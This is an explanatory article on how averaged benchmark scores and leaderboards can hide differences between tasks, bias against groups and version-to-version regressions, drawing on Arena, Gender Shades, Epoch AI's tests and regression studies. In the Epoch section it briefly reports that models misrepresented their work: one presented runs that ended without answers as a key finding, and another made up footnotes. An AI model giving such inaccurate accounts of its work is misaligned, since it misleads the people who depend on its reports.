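# Benchmark scores and task-specific behaviour: how average results can hide biases when an organisation chooses a model

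## What a benchmark score averages, and what the average can hide

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers and developers use benchmarks to compare models, especially large language models, the systems behind chatbots and most current AI products. A leaderboard publicly ranks models by their benchmark scores or by people's votes. Companies, hospitals and public agencies choosing a model often start with a leaderboard because it is free and reduces dozens of products to an ordered list.

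The order is based on an aggregate score, which is one number that averages results over many tasks, items or groups of people. Two models with the same aggregate score can make different mistakes, on different kinds of work and about different people, and an organisation that looks only at the score will not see the difference. A disaggregated result, which reports the same result separately for each task, item or group, shows some of the detail that the average hides, though how much depends on what the benchmark contained.

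### From single items to one index

An item is one question or one assignment. A scoring rule turns each answer into a number, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and the share of right answers is the model's score on that task. An index then combines several task scores into a weighted average:

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ, where w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ = 1

Each s is the score on one task and each w is that task's weight, its share of the total.

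Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently of their developers, publishes an index of this kind. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 covers nine evaluations in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), each worth 25% of the total. The weights within a category are uneven. A set of 91 tasks from simulated business projects makes up 15% of the whole index, while a set of 657 office workflows in finance, human resources, marketing, operations, sales and support makes up 5%. Human-resources work is only part of that 5%. The scoring rules also differ. On questions about long professional documents, an answer earns credit only if it meets every criterion. On the office workflows, a model can earn partial credit, but it gets zero if it breaks something it should have left alone. These weights and scoring rules are defensible, but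 other people could have chosen differently.

A single total can hide large differences between tasks. In a snapshot of the index by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, the model Mistral Large 4 has a total of 26.0, made up of 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general questions. Even within one task, a plain average treats every item as equally informative about ability, as Jo and Wilson (2026) point out in *Position*. Under item response theory, the statistical approach behind many school and university admission tests, two models with identical accuracy can receive different ability estimates if they fail on different items.

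### Rankings made from votes

Arena, a leaderboard that began as Chatbot Arena and was known as LMArena until January 2026, has no fixed questions. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes for one of them or for a tie. Arena's *FAQ* explains that only votes cast before the names appear count towards the ranking, and that the site converts them into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. It gives each AI model a strength β, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between the two strengths:

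P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(β_B − β_A))

The published ratings are the strengths that best fit all the votes. LMArena has also long reported confidence intervals, which show where neighbouring ranks are effectively tied.

Visitors unintentionally set the task weights in such a ranking through the prompts they type. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyses 135,634 votes on 53 models from April to July 2025. It sorts the prompts by topic and compares each topic's ranking with the overall one. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and AI development. More than 1,000 were just greetings, and visitors still picked a winner in 79% of those.

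The overall ranking held up well for some topics but not others. For server and storage questions, the rank correlation with the overall list was above 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. For data processing and analysis, which is closer to what many offices do, it fell to 0.60. None of the eight Claude models in the data ranked in the overall top 20, yet three were in the top five for data processing. The model minimax-m1 went from 19th overall to first in mathematics. Some of these changes will be noise, since a narrow topic has fewer votes per model, but minimax-m1 won 138 of its mathematics contests and lost 30, which is unlikely to be luck. The models are now too old for these figures to guide a purchase, but the finding that rankings depend on topic still holds.

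Votes also measure preference, which is related to correctness but distinct from it. Jung and colleagues report that when one answer to a mathematical question was right and the other wrong, voters chose the right one 74% of the time. Two language models marked the answers, and the analysis kept only cases where both models agreed. When both answers were right, voters still picked a winner in 56% of cases, apparently because of style.

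Developers have some influence over which scores appear. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents undisclosed private testing on Arena and selective reporting of the results. If a company tests many variants and publishes only the best result, luck inflates that result. Arena openly states that companies test unreleased models there under codenames, and that a score goes on the public board only if the company releases the model and the model meets Arena's policy.

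### A different mix of tasks

The average reflects a mix of work that someone else chose, whether it comes from votes or is computed from test results. In an invented benchmark with two tasks, for example, model A is strong on the first and weak on the second, while model B performs more evenly across both.

| | First task | Second task | Equal weights | 80% first, 20% second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
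| Model A | 95 | 70 | 82.5 | 90.0 |
| Model B | 85 | 82 | 83.5 | 84.4 |

A leaderboard with equal weights ranks B one point above A. An organisation with 80% of its work in the first task would do better with A, which scores 5.6 points higher with that weighting. A overtakes B once the first task makes up more than about 54.5% of the work, a small shift from equal weights.

Anyone with the separate task scores can redo this sum. In *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, Huang (2026) gives the general rule, which is to multiply a model's success rate on each type of task by that type's share of one's own work, then add up the products. This requires results for every model in the comparison on every type of task that has a share. If the benchmark contains nothing like an organisation's case notes, changing the weights cannot account for them.

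Huang applied the rule to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems drawn unevenly from 12 projects. Giving each project equal weight moved some scores by as much as 12.0 points. Huang also compared the top ten entries in all 45 possible pairs, counting a lead only if it was at least two points and unlikely to be due to chance. Five pairs had a stable winner, one had a result that depended on the mix of projects, and the other 39 were unresolved. This is perhaps the more useful result for a buyer, because it means that most of the order among the leading entries was not established under any mix. Models with similar index scores can also perform differently at work. The research group Epoch AI found two models roughly level on its Capabilities Index but 17 points apart on tasks from its own work.

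### Small groups inside a large average

Reweighting does not help when the average is right but the harm is concentrated in a small group. Suppose model A handles 90% of cases correctly for 95% of the people an organisation serves, and 40% for the remaining 5%. Its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 40 = 87.5%. Model B scores 87% for everyone. Model A ranks first even if the benchmark matches the organisation's clientele exactly, but it gets 60% of cases wrong in the smaller group, compared with 13% for model B. The two models would tie only if the smaller group made up 6% of the total.

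The practice of breaking results down by group owes much to *Gender Shades* (2018), which audited this sort of average in three commercial systems that classified photographed faces as female or male. Buolamwini and Gebru found that the two existing test sets they examined consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people (79.6% in one, 86.2% in the other), so they assembled 1,270 official portraits of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They labelled each portrait by skin type and gender, then computed error rates for the four combinations.

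| Error rate | All faces | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Results by gender alone or skin type alone would not have shown the full gap. IBM's error rate was 20.3% for women and 22.4% for darker-skinned people, but 34.7% for darker-skinned women. A weighted average could also hide this fault. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the new balanced set of portraits but 4.4% of IJB-A, an older test set from the US government. With IJB-A's proportions, the same system's four error rates would average about 5%, less than half the 12.1% on the balanced set.

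A follow-up study, *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019), found that all three companies named in the first audit released new versions within seven months, and that their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, had overall error rates of 8.66% and 6.60%, but their rates for darker-skinned women were 31.37% and 22.50%. Publishing results by group seems to have prompted the named companies to improve, although a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out that they would have improved anyway.

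### Answer formats, surrounding software and graders

Both at work and on a benchmark, a language model runs inside other software that supplies its instructions, gives it tools and controls when it stops. The two set-ups are rarely the same. In customer-service simulations from the tau2-bench benchmark, Huang found that o4-mini's success rate on telecom cases ranged from 42.1% to 98.9% across four run settings. That range is far wider than most gaps between adjacent models on a leaderboard.

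Format also matters in smaller ways. A benchmark that requires answers in a strict layout also tests whether the model can follow that layout, and a multiple-choice score may not predict how well a model writes a free-text summary. Jo and Wilson list phrasing, settings and surrounding context among the factors that systematically shift a model's results. Adding test items reduces random error but does not remove these systematic shifts.

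The choice of grader can also change which model ranks first. Many benchmarks now use an LLM judge, a language model that grades the outputs of other models. Huang reports that on one set of web-browsing tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest when human experts did the grading, and GPT-4o scored highest when an LLM judge did. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, which comes from the same developer as GPT-4o. One case does not prove favouritism, but a buyer would want to know how a benchmark's outputs were graded and, if an LLM judge was used, which model it was.

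### Test questions in the training data

Language models learn from enormous collections of text, which sometimes include benchmark questions. This is called contamination, and it means that a model's score partly reflects recall. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) describes a simple way to detect it. The researchers gave four public base models (models that have completed only the first stage of training) a few solved examples and one test question, then let each model keep writing after its answer. Some produced other questions from the same test, with the correct answers, none of which had been in the input.

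ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96% of a well-known set of programming problems in this way, including a spelling mistake in one of them, and 85% of a set of science questions. The researchers recalculated every score with the leaked items marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, moving it from first to last of the four models. Two of the others lost only 1.3 and 1.5 points. The adjustment is harsh, since the model could perhaps have solved some leaked items unaided. It also misses any questions that a model may have memorised but didn't reproduce.

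Developers can also tune a model towards a benchmark without showing it the test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* checks for this using 89 coding tasks whose requirements or starting code had been slightly altered. Kimi-K3.1-Pro solved 83.8% of the originals and 68.0% of the altered versions, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 75.8% and 62.5%. The altered tasks may be somewhat harder, which would explain part of the drop. Still, an organisation's own work will look more like the altered tasks than the originals.

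A benchmark that replaces an outdated one can have faults too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) described SWE-bench Verified as increasingly contaminated and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. After a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken.

### Traits that no item measures

A benchmark can have clean questions in a suitable mix and still measure the wrong trait. Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for whether a test measures what it is said to measure. It matters most for abstract qualities such as reasoning, safety or fairness, which nobody can observe directly.

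In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how well language-model benchmarks meet this standard. They used keyword and automatic screening to narrow 46,114 articles from six leading conferences to 522, which 29 expert reviewers then read. The reviewers kept 445 articles, each presenting a benchmark, and recorded what each benchmark was meant to measure, which tasks it used and how it was scored.

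Most of the articles (78.2%) defined the quality being measured, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, with several possible meanings or no clear one. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. All the items came from data that happened to be at hand in 12.3% of the benchmarks, and some of them did in another 27.0%. Bean and colleagues give the example of a school mathematics contest that forbids calculators. The contest uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on it will not predict how well the model handles awkward ones. Structured output formats were required by 21.1% of the benchmarks. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

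These figures are approximate. Agreement between two reviewers reading the same article was moderate (0.524, where 1 is perfect), and the review left out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review. Those benchmarks are unlikely to be much better, though nobody has counted.

None of the nine evaluations that Artificial Analysis describes in its index tests how a model treats different groups. For an organisation that handles records about people, this is the most obvious failure of validity. The closest evaluation is a set of 3,000 factual questions that counts wrong guesses, but it does not test what a model invents about a person in a file. A model's rank on the index therefore does not show how it treats women and men. The firm itself notes that the index may not apply directly to every use.

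### Three meanings of bias

Even a benchmark with "bias" in its name may miss the fault an organisation cares about, because people use the word for at least three things.

Unequal accuracy means a system is wrong more often for one group than for another. To find it, a tester needs the correct answer and a group label for every case, as in Gender Shades. Different treatment of identical cases means the output changes when only a personal attribute does. The usual check is a swap test, which runs the same input twice with one attribute changed and compares the outputs. A swap test on care records from London found summaries that changed with the person's gender. The test doesn't require correct answers, but someone has to judge whether a difference matters. The third fault is a fabricated attribute, a personal detail such as race, gender or income that the model states or relies on without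 support in the input. To find it, the tester has to trace each personal detail back to the input.

Any of these can occur without the others. Suppose a model adds "lives on a low income" to every summary it writes. A swap test would miss this because the two outputs match, even though the record does not support the detail in either. Or suppose a system judges everyone by the same rule, but the rule works better for men because men supplied most of the examples. Changing the stated gender would not change the output, but women would still get more wrong answers. The Gender Shades audit could only have found unequal accuracy. It had no pairs of portraits that differed in only one attribute, and the classifiers could not invent details about anyone because they could only return the labels "female" and "male".

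## Epoch AI: models tied on an index, 17 points apart on its own work

Epoch AI tracks trends in AI and publishes a widely used benchmark index. In 2026 it also began testing models on its own staff's work, so its results allow a fairly direct comparison between a model's place on an index and its usefulness to one organisation.

The idea began with Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch AI. *How close is AI to taking my job?* (Epoch AI, 2026) sets out his complaint that benchmarks favour tidy tasks with definite answers because they need quick, automatic marking. In February Ho tested AI on three jobs from Epoch's normal work, judging each result by whether he would actually use it, and AI failed all three. Claude Code rebuilt the interactive web page for an economic model, but many of its forecasts were far from the real model's. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article, but after about forty comments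 it still had so many small errors that Ho would rather have started again. ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text of an article onto a publishing site but made up the footnotes.

### Eleven tasks and a checklist

By October Epoch had turned this into a larger test, the Epoch Automation Reports (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Six models each attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Epoch took the tasks from its staff's regular work. Each model received about the same background information as a new employee, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

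Epoch graded the outputs by hand against a rubric, a checklist of the things it would look for when judging an employee's work. A score of 65% means the output met 65% of the items, and 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026).

Any score below 100% therefore means the model failed the task. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these outputs from an employee. A score of 65% also doesn't mean the model did 65% of the work, since the items it met may have been the easy ones. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could run.

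### A tie in October and a gap in November

In the October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the lead with 65% each. Mantell and Stewart also give them similar scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, 169 for GPT-6 Astra and 166 for Fable 5.1. Anyone who used the index to choose between them would have given up little performance on Epoch's tasks.

The next versions came out in November, and this time the index was a poor guide to how the models did on Epoch's own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested the two new models and four others. The two new models led the index with roughly equal scores, but on Epoch's work GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2's average of about 82%. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models analysed a data centre at the level Epoch expects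 of a contractor.

Epoch removes tasks that models can do, which makes it a little less striking that no model passed any task. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the October round after Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. Epoch now partly automates that step. A test that drops its easiest tasks will tend to show failure on the rest, and its averages from different months are not a clean measure of progress.

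### Failures that only the real tasks exposed

One October task was to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on the number of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) each model could use, and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. GPT-6 Astra then reported the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. An automatic check that looked only for a completed report might have passed it. Someone who knew how such experiments go wrong had to read the result and ask why so many answers were missing.

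For the graphic-design task, Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style, but the model produced a graph crowded with too much information. An Epoch designer given the same task drew a clean, simple chart. Overall, models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis and worst where they had to infer a pattern from examples or use judgement. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

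Hong found similar weaknesses in November. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to identify the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. That preference is a problem for any organisation that plans to let a model grade its own drafts.

### How much weight the 17 points can bear

With only 11 tasks, a 17-point gap between two models could be due to chance, depending on how much the gap varies from task to task. If its standard deviation across tasks were 25 points, the standard error of the average gap would be 25/√11, or about 7.5 points, and chance alone would rarely produce a gap of 17. If the standard deviation were 40 points, the standard error would be about 12, and chance could plausibly produce a gap that large. Running each task only once adds to the uncertainty, since the same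 model can do well on one run and badly on the next.

The tasks also come from a single organisation that publishes research. A housing office or an insurer does different work and has different standards for a good result. Hand grading can catch a misleading finding or an unreadable chart, but it depends on judgement, and two careful graders can disagree about whether a report focuses on the right point.

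The tests measured the quality of work on charts, data centres and experiments, and did not measure demographic bias.

### How the index combines benchmarks

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* puts many benchmarks on a single scale of capability. It uses item response theory instead of an average with fixed weights. It has to compare models even though few have been tested on all the same benchmarks. Old models have no scores on new benchmarks, and developers often skip old benchmarks that every new model would pass.

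*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Epoch's paper on the method, describes the solution as stitching benchmarks together. If model X took tests 1 and 2, and model Y took tests 2 and 3, then test 2 links the two models even though neither took everything. A common formula for the expected score of model m on benchmark b is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a_b × (C_m − D_b)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If a is 1 and the model's capability is one unit above the difficulty, it should score 73%. A computer adjusts all the capabilities and difficulties together until the expected scores fit the real ones as closely as possible.

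The raw units are arbitrary, so Epoch fixes two reference points. *Frontier Lag* (2026) gives them as 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5, and lists five groups of benchmarks behind the index: coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing. The two models came out about 14 months apart. At that pace, three points represent about two months of progress.

Each model has only one C in this formula. If a model does better at mathematics than its C predicts and worse at software, the formula treats both differences as error. Epoch also publishes separate scores by subject, which bring the differences back. According to Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra had an overall score of 166 when it first appeared on the index, two points ahead of Fable 5.1. It had the highest mathematics score of any model, 170. Its software score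 was 164, and Fable 5.1's was 167. (The overall scores differ slightly from the October ones because Epoch keeps updating the data.)

A company choosing a model for programming would therefore have had some reason to prefer the one with the lower overall score. The two subject scores are less helpful to many other buyers because neither covers graphic design or research planning, which made up part of Epoch's own test.

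### How often a model guesses

Highly ranked models also differ in what they do when they don't know the answer. Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge in which a model may decline to answer. The firm calls its measure the hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions declined)

The rate covers only the questions a model did not answer correctly. It is the share of those questions on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of responding "I don't know".

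Artificial Analysis gave a figure for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) and figures for three other models in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026).

| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Not given | 4% |

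In October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 169 on Epoch's index and Gemini 4 Argon scored 166. When Opus 5.5 could not answer a question correctly, it gave a wrong answer half the time; Argon almost never did. For an office that needs to know when information is missing, this difference could well matter more than the three-point gap on the index.

The rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly out of those it did not answer correctly, though it is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are wrong. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and has a rate of 59% gives about six wrong answers. A model that answers only 40 correctly and has a rate of 11% gives between six and seven. The rate needs to be read alongside accuracy, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero and be useless.

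It can also change quickly from one version to the next. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a fall from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points. The figure rose again to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which a buyer who had checked only the September result would have missed.

### The case for a single score

Aggregate scores are still useful. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, and an average over many benchmarks captures whatever the benchmarks have in common. In 1904, Charles Spearman noticed a similar pattern in people, whose scores on very different mental tests tend to rise and fall together. He proposed a common factor, general intelligence, to explain it.

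Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for a common factor in language models' performance. He gathered published scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, and 19 of the models had results on all five core tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and science. Principal component analysis finds the weighted combination of tests that captures the most variation between models. This combination accounted for 90% of the variance in the five tests (4.50 out of 5, with the tests on a common scale). In people, the comparable figure is usually between 40% and 60%.

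The common factor is also strong in larger samples. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used Artificial Analysis's results for 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance. There is also some evidence that the choice of benchmarks matters little for placing models on a broad scale. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compared Epoch's index with one made from different benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions.

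A large lead on an index is therefore good evidence that a model will do better at most kinds of work. Someone choosing between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are 20 points apart, could expect GPT-5 to do better at most of them without testing each one.

The same evidence is much weaker for choosing between two leading models. Part of the common factor comes from mixing old and new models, as Krakauer acknowledges, because later models are better at everything. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) argues that the dominant factor in such analyses is often a proxy for model size. Neither age nor size does much to distinguish candidates that are all large and were released within a few months of each other.

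Even with a correlation of 0.95 between two measures, close competitors can rank in a different order on each. If the correlation is r, knowing one measure leaves a fraction √(1 − r²) of the standard deviation of the other unexplained, which is 0.31 for r = 0.95. If the models in a sample have a standard deviation of 15 index points, the unexplained part is about 4.7 points, more than the three points that separated GPT-6 Astra from Fable 5.1 in October. An index should predict any single task less well than this, because 0.95 is the correlation between two averages, in which the peculiarities of single tasks have largely cancelled out.

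The common factor may also be weakening. On four benchmarks, Krakauer found that it explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among four models released since September 2024, when models trained to reason at length began to appear. The later group is so small that the drop could easily be due to which four models happened to have complete scores.

### How well rankings carry over to other tasks

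Benchmarks agree least when they test agents, systems in which a model uses tools to carry out work in several steps. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by Bandel and colleagues of six varied agent benchmarks. The rank correlations between them ranged from 0.32 to 0.85.

At the lower end of that range, the rankings change a lot. Among six models, if the leader falls to fifth place and the four behind it each move up one, the rank correlation is 0.43. A buyer who chose the top model would have ended up with the second worst. Some of this instability may come from the software around the models, since Bandel and colleagues also compared agent designs.

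Patel and colleagues also describe a contest with 149 teams in which agents handled industrial maintenance. The organisers ranked entries on a public test and then on a hidden one. On planning tasks, the two rankings of 20 teams had a correlation of 0.69, and average scores were 11.3 points lower on the hidden test. On tasks the agents had to carry out, the correlation was −0.13, but that result covers only 13 teams and is compatible with anything from −0.64 to 0.45, so it is at most a reason for caution.

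Model rankings seem to carry over better from one benchmark to another when the tasks are alike. *AgentVQA* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work from images, ranked models rather differently from three general benchmarks, with correlations of 0.44, 0.59 and 0.67. Its rankings on spatial planning were much closer to those of a separate interactive test of physical tasks, with a correlation of 0.895 over 12 models. This difference is in the expected direction, but it comes from only one well-matched pair, and the general comparisons used small samples of 150 to 250 questions.

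Two tests of realistic work can rank the leading models differently. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) worked with 14 specialist partners to make 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance, and ranked recent models on them in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. GPT-6.2 Astra, the model that trailed by 17 points on Epoch's work, came first overall, although Kan and colleagues judged it bad at software engineering. They deliberately left government work out of GDPx, so a public agency would have as little reason to rely on that ranking as on Epoch's.

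## From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6: items that got worse while the average rose

An organisation usually can't keep a suitable model for long, because developers retire old versions. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring most of its models, and will shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, sixteen months after releasing it. A newer version usually has a higher average score, but it may fail on work that the old one handled well.

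An item-level regression is a test item that a new model version fails reliably more often than the old one. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) counts these items across three successive OpenAI models: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6, but the method works for any update.

### 900 items, 50 answers each

Xu and Wu used 500 graduate-level questions from SuperGPQA, 100 olympiad mathematics problems from Omni-MATH, and all 300 prompts in IFBench, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions about its output. They gave each model every item 50 times, each time in a new conversation, and collected 135,000 answers between 30 July and 13 August 2026. Requests for the same item differed only in the model's name, as they would if a company switched versions and left the rest of its software unchanged.

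They picked the three benchmarks from eleven candidates after a small trial. An item that every model always gets right, or always gets wrong, cannot show a change, so they wanted benchmarks with plenty of items between these extremes. In a sample of 30 items from the popular MMLU-Pro, only 2 were in between. This choice made changes easier to detect, so the study probably found more of them than it would have on routine work that models rarely get wrong.

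### How an item counts as worse

In an invented example, an item asks for a summary of a letter in exactly three sentences. The old model passes 45 times in 50 and the new one 28 times, so the pass rate falls from 90% to 56%.

Luck could explain some of that fall. If the version made no difference, the 27 failures would be scattered at random over the two versions' 100 answers. Fisher's exact test calculates how often a random split into two groups of 50 would be at least as uneven as 5 failures against 22. This probability, called a p-value, is about 0.0002.

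Testing hundreds of items creates another problem. With a cut-off of 0.05 for each item, chance alone could flag as many as 15 of 300 unchanged items. Xu and Wu therefore control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged items, at 5%. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure does this by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest and giving each rank k its own limit:

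limit = 0.05 × k / number of items

The procedure finds the highest rank at which the p-value is within the limit for that rank, then flags that item and all those with smaller p-values. If the invented item had the 20th smallest p-value of 300, its limit would be about 0.0033 and it would easily be flagged. If it were the only item with a low p-value, its limit would be 0.00017 and it would narrowly miss being flagged.

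A change can be statistically significant and still too small to matter, so Xu and Wu also require the pass rate to move by at least 20 percentage points. The invented item's pass rate fell by 34 points, so it counts as reliably worse, but an item that went from 50 passes to 42 would not, whatever its p-value. A remaining item counts as practically equivalent if the 95% confidence interval for its change lies entirely within 20 points in either direction, and as inconclusive otherwise.

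Finally, Xu and Wu checked how much change their procedure would find by chance alone. For the invented item, this means randomly reassigning the 100 answers, 50 to each version. The two versions' scores then usually differ by 10 points or less, and only by chance. Xu and Wu shuffled every item this way and reran the full classification, 1,000 times over. For every benchmark and every pair of models, at least 95% of the shuffles produced no reliably changed items.

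Sampling luck therefore cannot explain the overall pattern, though single items could still be false alarms. The study flagged 457 changes, and a 5% false discovery rate allows for about 23 false alarms among them. The study also tested the models one after another, so a temporary fault in OpenAI's service during one model's test would look like a difference between versions.

### Losses inside a rising average

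| Update | Benchmark | Change in average (points) | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Omni-MATH | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Omni-MATH | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
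| | Omni-MATH | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

All three averages rose from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, but the newer model did reliably worse on 56 of the 900 items and better on 92. On IFBench, it improved on 34 items and declined on 25, and the average rose by 1.9 points. If a company's work resembled those 25 items, switching to GPT-5.5 because of its higher average would have given the company worse results. In the next update, the mathematics average fell by 4.1 points, but results improved on 9% of the problems.

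Some of the losses were within a single subject. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average on SuperGPQA's 57 medical questions fell by 3.2 points while the benchmark as a whole rose by 2.3. The medical average then rose by 6.2 points with Sol. The law score rose by 24 points and then fell by 6, but the sample had only six law questions.

The 20-point minimum is a judgement, and it affects some benchmarks more than others. Raising it to 25 points reduces the share of IFBench items counted as worse after the first update only from 8.3% to 7.3%, but it halves the share for mathematics, from 6 problems in 100 to 3.

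A buyer could not have seen any of this in the headline figures when Sol came out in July. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) gave Sol 59 points on the firm's index, one behind the leader. That score was for Sol at maximum effort, whereas Xu and Wu used medium effort for all three models.

An organisation should not apply the percentages in the table directly to its own work. They come from one vendor's models answering public questions, and the prompts contained no case files or house rules. Xu and Wu also did not measure demographic bias.

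### A loss that depended on the format rule

Sol scores lower than GPT-5.5 on IFBench, but the gap nearly disappears under more forgiving scoring. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark, which adds 58 kinds of checkable rule to ordinary chatbot requests, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. Under strict scoring, a program checks the answer exactly as the model wrote it.

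Loose scoring comes from IFEval, an older benchmark. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, noticed that a program could reject an email with the required closing sentence just because the model had put the sentence in bold. They added three clean-up steps: one removes bold and italic markers, one removes the first line (often something like "Sure, here it is:") and one removes the last line. The program tries every combination of these steps, including none, and passes the answer if any of the eight resulting versions follows the rule.

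Sol's strict score was 3.9 points below GPT-5.5's, but its loose score was only 0.04 points lower. Of Sol's 15,000 answers, 1,352 (9.0%) passed only under loose scoring, compared with 771 (5.1%) for GPT-5.5. Most of the apparent decline was therefore in exact compliance with the format, though perhaps not all of it, because some wrong answers also pass under loose scoring. For example, Zhou and colleagues warn that deleting the first line can bring an overlong answer under its word limit.

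Whether the 3.9 points matter depends on how the output is used. A caseworker who opens a summary and finds "Here is the summary:" at the top will skip the line. A program that reads the case number from the first line may reject the file or store the introduction in the case-number field. For an organisation with such software, the strict score is the relevant one, and the update would break about four more outputs in every hundred on tasks like these. The organisation could have its software remove the extra line, but it would need to test that change too, because the software would then delete a real first line from any answer without an introduction.

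### Why one run is not enough

Most published comparisons run each item once per model. The invented item would then appear to get worse only if the old version passed and the new one failed. The chance of that is 0.90 × 0.44, or about 40%, so a single comparison would miss this large drop about 60% of the time. An item whose pass rate stayed at 70% would still appear to get worse 21% of the time (0.70 × 0.30).

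Xu and Wu tried this with their own data by drawing one of the 50 answers at random for each item and model. Across the table's nine rows, 175 items went from right to wrong. Only 87 of these were among the 202 reliable losses that the full procedure had found, and eight had reliably improved.

Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, had found much the same in small open models, using 2,000 multiple-choice questions and ten runs per question. When Llama 3.1 replaced Llama 3, comparing a single run of each missed 179 of 425 real changes (42%). Of the 329 changes it flagged, 83 (25%) were false alarms. The abstract reports that 25% of unchanged items were wrongly flagged, and Xu and Wu repeat this, but the paper's counts put that share at about 5%.

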